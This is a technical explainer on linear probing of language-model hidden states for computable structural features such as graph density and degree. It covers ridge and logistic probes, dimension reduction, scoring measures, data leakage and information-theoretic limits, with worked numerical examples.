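# Linear Probing of Language Model Hidden States for the Structural Features of Problems

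## Hidden states, structured problems and the idea of a probe

A linear probe is a small regression that predicts a known fact about an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The network stays fixed and only the regression is trained. Researchers use probes to find out what information those numbers carry and at which depth of the network it becomes easy to read. They first used probes on language mostly to study grammar, and later turned to structural features of problems, such as the density of a graph, the candidates for an empty Sudoku cell or the depth of a step in a proof. A program can compute each of these features exactly, so the correct values are not in dispute, but researchers disagree about what it means when a probe can predict them.

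### From text to hidden states

Graph colouring is a convenient problem to follow into a model. The task is to give every node of a graph a colour so that no two joined nodes share one, using as few colours as possible. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, tested language models on this and three other optimization problems. They illustrate the standard text format with a graph that begins like this:

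```
p edge 100 1902
e 1 2
e 1 6
e 1 10
```

The header gives 100 nodes and 1,902 edges, and each line after it names one edge. The whole text is an instance, meaning one specific graph colouring problem. A structural feature is a property of an instance that a program can compute exactly. One example is density, the share of possible edges that are present. With $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, density equals $2m/(n(n-1))$, which is 0.384 for this graph. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there, and the mean degree is $2m/n$, or 38.04. A program can compute density and mean degree from the header alone, but to find the maximum degree it has to count each node's edges in the lines that follow.

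Language models work on tokens rather than characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, fragments of words, short runs of digits, spaces and line breaks. *VASAE* (2026), a study of the internal vectors of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, gives that model's vocabulary size as 128,256. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for the company's two open models. A tokenizer may well split the edge count 1902 into two tokens, 190 and 2.

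The model swaps each token for a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then works on the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

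$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. At the top of the stack, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, that state is a running total. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, specifies that it measures everything that passes to the next layer, not just one layer's contribution. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, persists unless a later layer deletes it. A feature that a probe decodes after layer 20 may therefore have been added at layer 3, and the layer with the best probe score need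 not be the one that computed the feature.

What a hidden state can encode also depends on its position, because attention in these models can draw only on the current token and the tokens before it. At the end of the header line, the hidden state can depend on 100 and 1902, so it could encode the density. It could not encode the maximum degree, because no edge has appeared yet, and a probe that predicted the maximum degree well from that position would have to be exploiting something else. A hidden state can reflect the entire graph only at the end of the text.

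A model computes many hidden-state numbers for a single problem. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists models ranging from gpt-oss-20b, with 24 layers of 2,880 numbers per token, to Llama 70B, with 80 layers of 8,192. If an edge line takes six tokens, the graph above takes more than 11,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B computes about 1.5 billion hidden-state numbers for this one graph. Da Ros and colleagues keep only the final layer and pool its hidden states into a single vector, for example by averaging over tokens. Each graph then provides the probe with one vector and one label, such as 0.384.

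### Where probes came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without having any built in.

The term "probe" and the practice of fitting one to each layer come from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of an image network, and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points at once. The probes had their own weights and did not affect the network. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, probe error fell almost continuously with depth,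 from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

The probes improved with depth even though later layers cannot hold more information about the photograph's class than earlier ones, since each layer computes its output from its input. Alain and Bengio attribute this to the network rearranging information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrate it with a picture of a lion and the same lion as raw bytes, where only the picture would help a person recognize the danger. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a piece of information is rather than how much information is present.

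The same paper gave an early reason for caution about probe results, because it showed that probe error can fall from layer to layer even when the network has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through layers with random weights.

A second warning came from research on sentence vectors. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length, the words in it and their order from a vector representing the whole sentence. Always guessing the most common of eight length ranges would have been right 20.1% of the time. The classifiers reached 82% to 87% on vectors from a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. But they also reached 45% to 65% on averages of the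 sentence's word vectors, even though an average does not contain a count. Adi and colleagues found that this was possible because word vectors cancel out more as more of them are averaged, which makes the resulting vector smaller. Classifiers using the averages could also tell which of two words came first with 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, although averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues suggest that this is because some words tend to come before others in English.

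Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, applied the method to a structured problem. They trained small recurrent networks to evaluate nested sums, then tested which of two procedures the best-performing network followed. A recursive procedure evaluates each bracket separately and stores the intermediate results. A cumulative procedure keeps a running total for the whole expression. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), after reading the 3, the recursive procedure holds −1 and the cumulative one holds 6. A program can compute both series of values for any expression, so Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each series from the network's hidden states. On 5,000 nine-number expressions, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52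 with the recursive ones. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative procedure, though the match is imperfect on expressions that nest to the right.

### Why structured problems make good targets

Good labels have been harder to obtain for most language probes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) takes its part-of-speech labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels from human annotators. It has 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. Annotators make mistakes and disagree over hard cases, and labeling more sentences costs money.

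Computing the degree of a node requires no judgement, and a generator can produce as many new graphs as an experiment needs. The main constraint is then the computation needed to run the model. Da Ros and colleagues had 8,278 graph-colouring instances available but used 413 to keep the computation feasible.

Researchers can also adjust a problem's difficulty. Hupkes and colleagues trained their networks on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested them on every length up to nine, including lengths not seen in training. Difficulty can be adjusted in graphs by changing the number of nodes and edges, and in Sudoku by changing the number of cells already filled in. The wording of a problem can also change without changing the answer. Da Ros and colleagues wrote each instance in the standard format, in plain English sentences and in a code-like notation, and the graph's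 density is the same in all three. If a probe's score changes a lot with the format, it depends on something other than the graph.

Perhaps the largest advantage of structured problems is control over which features are correlated. In English, word order is correlated with word choice, and Adi and colleagues could not separate the two without making the sentences unnatural. A graph generator can fix the numbers of nodes and edges and vary only how the edges are arranged. Researchers do not necessarily use this control. Ready-made benchmarks have their own correlations, and several popular features, including density and mean degree, are simple functions of the numbers of nodes and edges.

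A structural feature is a property of the problem, and its value does not depend on whether a network processes the instance. In interpretability research, "feature" often means something inside the network instead. Barez and colleagues, for example, define it as a geometric structure in the network's internal vectors that corresponds to a concept and affects behaviour.

### Three claims behind a good score

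Belinkov found that researchers had taken good probe scores as signs of quality, readability, extractability or usability, often without defining these terms. Most claims about structural features are that the feature is decodable, that the model computed it, or that the model uses it, and each of these needs a different kind of evidence.

A feature is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it for instances not used to fit the probe. A good score on these held-out instances is enough to support this claim, but the claim is narrow. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that statements about linear representation are well defined only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. If a probe recovers density from the last layer of one Llama model, this does not show that a probe could do so from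 another layer or for another family of graphs. A poor score shows even less, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, at least not usefully, but Barez and colleagues list that inference among the misuses of probing.

The claim that a model computed a feature needs more evidence than successful decoding, because decoding is easy when the input nearly states the answer. Suppose every graph in a dataset has 100 nodes. Density is then the edge count divided by 4,950, so a probe that can recover an edge count of 1,902 from the header can also recover the density. Maximum degree can be estimated from the header too, even though the text never states it. If the 1,902 edges were placed at random, the degrees would average about 38 with a standard deviation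 of just under 5, and the largest would usually be near 50, so a guess based on the header alone could come within a few edges. Supporting the claim therefore requires comparing the probe's results with predictions from simple properties of the input, with probes on an untrained network, and with control tasks, whose random labels a probe can learn only by memorizing.

The model may also compute a feature without using it. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to the procedure, since the probe is trained after the model has learned its task and the probe's score does not depend on the model's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training data in which every example had the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task, and found that a probe could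 still learn to predict it from the model's hidden states. However, Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a property was to extract, the more the model's predictions agreed with it. Decodability is therefore a reason to suspect use, though a weak one. An intervention gives better evidence because it changes the hidden state during a run and measures the effect on the output. If the model relies on density, then shifting the density that a probe reads should shift the model's answers about the graph in the matching direction.

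Hupkes and colleagues inferred the second of these claims directly from the first, writing that high accuracy indicates that the information "is indeed computed by the network". Their experiment supports this conclusion better than high accuracy alone would, because they compared two targets that a program derives from the same expressions and found that one fitted far better than the other. But the network's output was a linear function of its last hidden state, so the total had to be linearly decodable at the end of an expression if the network was accurate. The informative results were therefore those from earlier steps, though the probes could not show whether the network relied on the running total at those steps. According to Barez and colleagues, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) were the first to show that a trained probe can be used to steer a model's behaviour.

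## How a linear probe is fitted and scored

Fitting the regression is the quick part of a probing experiment. Much of the score depends on which hidden states the researcher chooses beforehand, and which test instances and measure they choose afterward.

### From instances to one vector each

Fitting a linear probe starts with a set of instances and a program that computes each label. The labels have to vary, because researchers cannot learn anything about node count from a probe if every graph has 100 nodes. The researcher then runs the frozen model over the text of each instance, without generating an answer, and saves hidden states. The conditions of this run have to be the same for every instance. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes to detect claims that a source text does not support. During development they accidentally used one numerical precision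 for fitting and another for testing, which lowered the probes' AUC by between 0.02 and 0.16. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

Researchers rarely save every hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B would produce about 600 billion numbers for 413 graphs the size of the 100-node example. Saving only one vector per layer for each graph reduces this to 54 million.

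One way to choose the layer and token position is to fit a probe for every combination and keep the best. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the computation required grows with the number of layers times the number of positions. For 32 layers and 11,000 tokens, that is 352,000 probes for a single feature. Common shortcuts are to use a middle layer and either the last token of the input or a token tied to the feature, such as the end of a name.

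Dimofte and colleagues studied the choice of layer and token position in two language models that navigate mazes written as text, using probes to predict the model's next move. In gpt-oss-20b, probe accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. Position mattered more. They ranked positions by how much probability a readout of the hidden state gave to direction words. At every layer, probes on the top-ranked positions beat probes on random positions by 0.12 to 0.16 in accuracy averaged over the four moves. A poor score at one badly chosen token is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't encode the feature. Da Ros and colleagues avoided searching over layers by using only the final one, at the risk of missing the best layer.

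If the target describes a whole instance, the researcher also has to pool. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate, and last-token pooling keeps only the final state. Each loses something different:

- If a single token out of 11,000 carries the edge count, it contributes 1/11,000 of the mean, and variation among the other tokens can drown it out.
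- The maximum preserves that token's value only in coordinates where it exceeds all the others. It also mixes coordinates from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed for any of them.
- Of the earlier tokens, the last state contains only what attention has moved there.

Pooling over a subset of tokens is often better than pooling over all of them. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the answer they were checking and left out the source text, because it is the same for supported and unsupported answers to the same question.

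Just before fitting the probe, the researcher standardizes each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training instances and dividing by its standard deviation.

### Ridge and logistic regression

For a numerical target such as density, the usual probe is a ridge regression. Let the $n$ standardized states be the rows of a matrix $X$ with $d$ columns, and let $y$ hold the targets minus their mean. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimize $\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the solution is

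$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how heavily the fit penalizes large weights, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares. The prediction for a new state $x$ is $w \cdot x$ plus the mean target.

Four instances with two-dimensional states are enough to work this out by hand. Take the states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with targets 2, −2, 1 and −1. Both are already centred. Then

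$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix}4\\ 2\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the weights are (4/2, 2/2) = (2, 1), and the probe fits every target exactly. With $\lambda = 2$ they are (4/4, 2/4) = (1, 0.5), and the predictions shrink to 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

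where $\hat y_i$ is a prediction and $\bar y$ the mean target. The squared errors add up to 2.5 and the squared targets to 10, so the training R² falls from 1 to 0.75.

Researchers standardize the coordinates because the penalty otherwise falls mostly on those with little variance, whether or not they are useful. In the same example, suppose the first coordinate were ten times larger, so that the first two states were (10, 0) and (−10, 0). With $\lambda = 2$, the first weight would be 40/202, or about 0.198, and the predictions for those states would be ±1.98, which is hardly shrunk. The other two predictions would still shrink by half.

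For a yes-or-no target, such as whether 7 is a candidate for a Sudoku cell, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)})$, and minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. No closed formula gives the solution, so a program finds it by repeated small improvements.

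Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAPTOR* why the penalty is hard to omit here. If some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, doubling the weights always lowers the first term. With one positive instance at $x = 1$, one negative at $x = -1$ and $b = 0$, this term is 0.31 for a weight of 1 and 0.007 for a weight of 5, and it keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. Without a penalty, the weights therefore grow without limit, but any penalty above zero prevents this.

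The size of the penalty has to be chosen using data that the probe was not fitted on. Gao and colleagues used about 64% of their instances for fitting, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They fitted a probe for each candidate penalty, kept the penalty with the highest validation accuracy and refitted the probe on the fitting and validation sets combined before testing. Across six models and six datasets, tuning raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 percentage points compared with a fixed penalty. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) instead used leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate penalty by predicting each training instance with a probe fitted on all the others.

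### More dimensions than instances

A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. If it is fitted to only a few hundred instances, there are more unknowns than equations, so an unpenalized regression can usually fit any labels exactly, including random ones.

Without the penalty, the training data do not determine the weights when $d$ exceeds $n$. For example, suppose two instances have states (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets $a$ and $b$. The weights $(a + t,\, b + t,\, -t)$ fit both exactly for every value of $t$, but their prediction for a new state (0, 0, 1) is $-t$, which could be any number. In the formula, $X^\top X$ has no inverse when $d$ exceeds $n$, but $X^\top X + \lambda I$ has one for every positive $\lambda$. With the penalty, there is therefore one solution, which has small weights but fits the training data imperfectly.

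*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies probes for malicious instructions in the input to a model that operates a computer, shows this at full scale. Its probe used 107,520 numbers per input. When trained on shuffled labels, the probe still reached an AUC of 1.000 on the training data, but only 0.492 on the real test labels, about what guessing gives.

A perfect training score does not show whether a probe is good or bad. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which image networks fitted random labels almost perfectly. The same networks also did well on new images when trained on the true labels.

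A linear probe can overfit even when there are more training instances than dimensions. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 training instances and at most 5,120 dimensions, but the AUC of their unconstrained probes was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Restricting the probes to 512 dimensions cut the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013.

A probe trained on too little data can also miss a feature that the hidden states encode. *Before the Choice* (2026) used states of 5,376 dimensions, and one control probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 generated problems to 852.

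### Reducing the dimensions

Rathmayr and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) for that reduction. PCA finds perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, ordered by how much the training states vary along them, and the researcher keeps the first $k$. Da Ros and colleagues kept 128 directions, or $n - 1$ if that was smaller, where $n$ is the number of training instances, because $n$ centred points span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. They then fitted a ridge regression with a penalty of 10.

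A probe on principal components is still linear, because the projection is a linear map and combines with the regression into a single weight vector on the original state. The projection only limits which weight vectors are possible. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the projection and a well-tuned penalty could replace each other, though the penalty performed slightly better.

PCA does not use the target, so it can discard the direction that encodes it. In the stretched example above, with states (±10, 0) and (0, ±1), the first component is the first coordinate. Keeping only that component would lose all information about a target that depends on the second coordinate. Standardizing removes this difference in scale, but PCA then favours directions in which many coordinates vary together, so it can still discard a feature confined to a few coordinates.

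How much predictive power is lost when a regression's inputs are reduced to fewer components depends on the data. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, predicted the latitude of places from their names with Llama-2-7B. Reducing the hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 300 components lowered R² only from 0.88 to 0.86. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found a much larger loss in a regression that predicts a speech model's hidden states from properties of speech. Reducing its 100-number word vectors to 25 components left about 57% of their contribution, and reducing them to 10 left about 29%. A low score after a severe reduction may therefore be caused by the reduction. Because R² tends to rise with the number of inputs, Barenholtz compared representations of different sizes at the same number of components.

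### Measures that disagree

For numerical targets, studies report several measures besides R². The mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction error, in the target's own units. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) compares only the order of the predictions and targets. Da Ros and colleagues mainly report the share of predictions within 1% of the true value, so they can compare probing with direct querying, where they ask the model for the number.

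| Targets | Predictions | R² | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | 102, 204, 306 | 0.997 | 4 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 100, 200, 300 | 1, 2, 3 | −5.86 | 198 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 199, 200, 201 | 200, 200, 200 | 0 | 0.67 | undefined | 3 of 3 |

In the first row, every prediction is 2% too high. No prediction is within 1%, but R² is nearly perfect because the errors are tiny relative to the spread of the targets. In the second row, the predictions are in the right order but their values are useless. R² is negative because always guessing the mean would do better. The third row is the most misleading, because a probe that has learned only the average gets every instance within 1% when the targets barely differ. The share within 1% therefore needs to be read alongside the spread of the targets, and a high R² does not mean that the probe recovers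 exact values.

For yes-or-no targets, accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare. A graph with 100 nodes and 200 edges has 4,950 pairs of nodes, and a probe that always answers "not joined" is right for 96% of them. Its AUC is only 0.5, because it gives every pair the same score. But AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases. If a probe gives two positive cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and two negative cases 0.7 and 0.6, its AUC is 1, although a cut-off at 0.5 labels all four positive and so gets both negatives wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues found a milder case of this. Their best probe had a higher AUC than a purpose-built detector (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1 at the default cut-off (0.763 against 0.792). F1 combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

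### Probes for pairs

Some structural features belong to two items at once, such as the distance between two nodes or whether an edge joins them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, devised a widely used probe for this case. Their target was the grammatical tree of a sentence, in which the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away, although "store" stands right next to "was". The probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps hidden states into a space where squared distance should match tree distance:

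$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training minimizes the absolute difference between the predicted and true distances, averaged over the word pairs in each sentence. A second probe predicts a word's depth in the tree as $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$. The tree recovered from the predicted distances is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, reports that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones. One reason is that plain distances cannot match the path lengths in some trees. If a node has three neighbours, each neighbour is one step from that node and two steps from the other neighbours. With plain distances, the central node would have to be the midpoint of each pair of neighbours, which is impossible. With squared distances, the neighbours can be placed one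 unit from the centre in three perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2. The same construction works for any tree, given enough dimensions.

$B$ is a linear map, and *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) calls this design a linear probe, but its prediction is quadratic in the hidden states. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, use a different nonlinear step when they probe for distance and adjacency between statements in a proof. They take the absolute difference of the two statements' hidden states in each coordinate and fit a linear map to the result. Their depth probe is a plain weighted sum of the coordinates of one statement's hidden state, which they train to score each statement above those one level shallower.

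These targets require some such nonlinear step. A weighted sum of $h_i - h_j$ changes sign when the two items swap places, whereas a distance stays the same. Fitting a linear map to the two concatenated states does not help much, because it gives one score for the first item plus another for the second. Such a sum cannot express, for instance, whether two nodes lie in the same half of a graph. A pair probe that scores well therefore shows that a relation is decodable after a stated nonlinear step, which is a weaker result than linear decodability from the hidden states themselves.

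### Splits and leakage

A test score is meaningful only if the test instances are new to the probe. Leakage occurs when information about them reaches the fit, most obviously through near-duplicates. A dataset may contain the same graph in three text formats, or with its nodes renumbered, and a probe that has memorized one copy can score well on another. All versions of an instance, and every node, cell or reasoning step taken from it, need to be on the same side of the split.

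Pairs require more care because two pairs can share an item. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicts how similar a model's hidden states are for two words, and it holds out whole words rather than pairs. It also uses only the training words to compute the mean that it subtracts from the hidden states. The same rule applies to standardization and PCA, which can leak information about the test data if they are fitted on the full dataset.

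Choosing the best layer by its test score tends to inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a probe does no better than guessing at any of 32 layers, and the test set has 100 yes-or-no instances. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard error of 5 points, and if the layers were independent, the best of them would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. It is largest for small test sets, which are common in this field.

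Unusually, Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they scored about 944 configurations on their test set and chose the number of components there too. To estimate how much this inflated their results, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations of settings on one half of the test set and scored it on the other half. The estimated inflation in AUC was only 0.002, on a test set of 2,700 responses. It is safer to choose the layer on validation data, as Gao and colleagues did, or to fix it in advance. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report the trend across layers rather than only the peak, and to repeat the fit with several random seeds and splits.

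Even a clean random split shows only that a probe works on new instances of the same kind. A dataset might contain equal numbers of sparse graphs, with densities around 0.1, and dense graphs, with densities around 0.5, and have a standard deviation of 0.05 within each family. A probe that only recognized the family and predicted its average density would reach an R² of 0.94. Training the probe on one generator's graphs and testing it on another's would reveal this shortcut.

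Gurnee and Tegmark had the same worry about geography, since a probe could place every city at the centre of its country even if the model did not encode location. They therefore held out entire countries. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. Holding out countries raised the error for the largest Llama 2 model from 0.071 to 0.164. Barenholtz held out whole continents and measured R², which fell below zero for every representation tested, including those from two language models.

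The two results conflict less than they appear to, because holding out a continent leaves a bigger gap than holding out a country, and R² measures absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also got absolute position wrong for held-out countries, even where relative position was right. The distinction between absolute and relative position is useful for problems that vary in size. If a probe trained on graphs of up to 100 nodes ranks 200-node graphs correctly by maximum degree but has a negative R², the probe direction still carries information about the feature, and only the conversion into degrees has failed. If the ranking is also wrong, the probe had learned something particular to small graphs.

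## What linear decoding can show in theory

The usual argument for probing for structural features is that a model's layers make information more accessible, as Alain and Bengio argued for image networks. By the data-processing inequality, hidden states cannot contain more information about a feature than the input does. If the text of a graph already determines its density, for example, a probe that finds the density in the hidden states has not found new information.

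### Information cannot increase

The entropy of a feature $T$ measures uncertainty about its value, $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$. A feature with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state $R$ is known, the information that $R$ contains about $T$ is $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. For an input text $S$, the data-processing inequality is

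$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

A program can compute a structural feature exactly from the text, so $H(T \mid S) = 0$ and the text contains all $H(T)$ bits.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that hidden states normally contain as much information as the text itself. They assume that no two inputs produce the same hidden state, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than texts (they ignore the limited precision of computer numbers). Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the text from the hidden states. They proved this for BERT, a language model from Google, but the argument doesn't depend on training and applies equally to a network with random weights. They conclude that asking whether hidden states contain grammatical information makes little sense, because the answer is known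 in advance.

They also conclude that researchers should use the strongest probe available. A probe's average log loss can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the state's information about the feature. Suppose the feature has 2 bits of entropy. A linear probe with a loss of 1.2 bits shows that the state contains at least 0.8 bits of information about it, and a deep network with a loss of 0.1 bits shows at least 1.9. On this view there is no reason to prefer the linear probe, and no difference between finding a feature in the state and learning to compute it.

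This advice has an odd consequence for structural features. A strong enough probe could reconstruct the edge list from the hidden states and compute the maximum degree itself. Its perfect score would show only that the text determines the maximum degree, which we already know. Pimentel and colleagues accept the general point, writing that perfect probes provide insights about language and not about the representations.

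Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that real probes measure something other than how much information a representation contains. They used deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's hidden states and from fastText vectors, which represent a word without its context. By their theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information as the word alone. But in Basque the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.29 with fastText, and BERT did better in just five languages. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They concede that BERT may make information easier to extract, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously.

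### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition a few months earlier. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and measure how much the input helps the best predictor in that family:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

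Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it receives $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without $X$. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains linear predictors of a number, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is the best achievable R² multiplied by the target's variance. The R² of a well-fitted linear probe therefore estimates usable information.

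Encryption shows how far information and usable information can differ. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But for a reader who cannot break the code, the encrypted message contains close to zero usable information, and decrypting it increases that amount.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, explains that there is no contradiction because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Whether a layer can make information more usable depends on the family of predictors. A linear probe placed after a linear layer is still a linear function of that layer's input, so a linear layer can never increase the information usable by linear probes.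 A nonlinear layer can, because a linear probe on its output may compute a function that no linear probe on its input could.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply similar reasoning to learning. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and they argue that computation can increase it. In Conway's Game of Life, one of their examples, a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the grid exactly, but a limited observer does better by learning about the moving shapes that emerge. Structural features, such as the candidates of a Sudoku cell, are similarly a useful shortcut for a solver with limited computing power, though an unlimited solver would not need them.

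Usable information depends on the family of probes chosen, so the choice needs a reason. The reason for choosing linear probes is that the parts of a transformer start by applying a linear map to the hidden state, so a later layer can read a linearly decodable feature in one step. But the falling probe error in Alain and Bengio's untrained network suggests that usable information can also rise without training.

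### Two bits and their XOR

The smallest example of this uses two independent input bits, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their XOR is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The input determines the XOR, so it contains 1 bit of information about the XOR.

A linear probe on the input computes a score $w_1a + w_2b + c$. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first two scores therefore can't both be negative while the other two are both positive, as a correct classifier would require. The best logistic regression gives every input a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the usable information is 0 bits. The best R² is also 0. (A linear cut-off can still classify three of the four inputs correctly, so accuracy alone makes the probe look better than it is.)

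Now add a hidden layer with two units, each of which replaces negative values with 0:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

| $a, b$ | XOR | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals the XOR in every case, so a linear probe on the hidden layer reaches an R² of 1. The information usable by a logistic regression rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

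The same step also loses information. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state, so the state contains only 1.5 of the original 2 bits, and the best R² for predicting $a$ drops from 1 to 0.5. The layer makes one feature easier to decode but partly erases another. A transformer with spare dimensions can avoid this trade-off by keeping the original bits in the residual stream.

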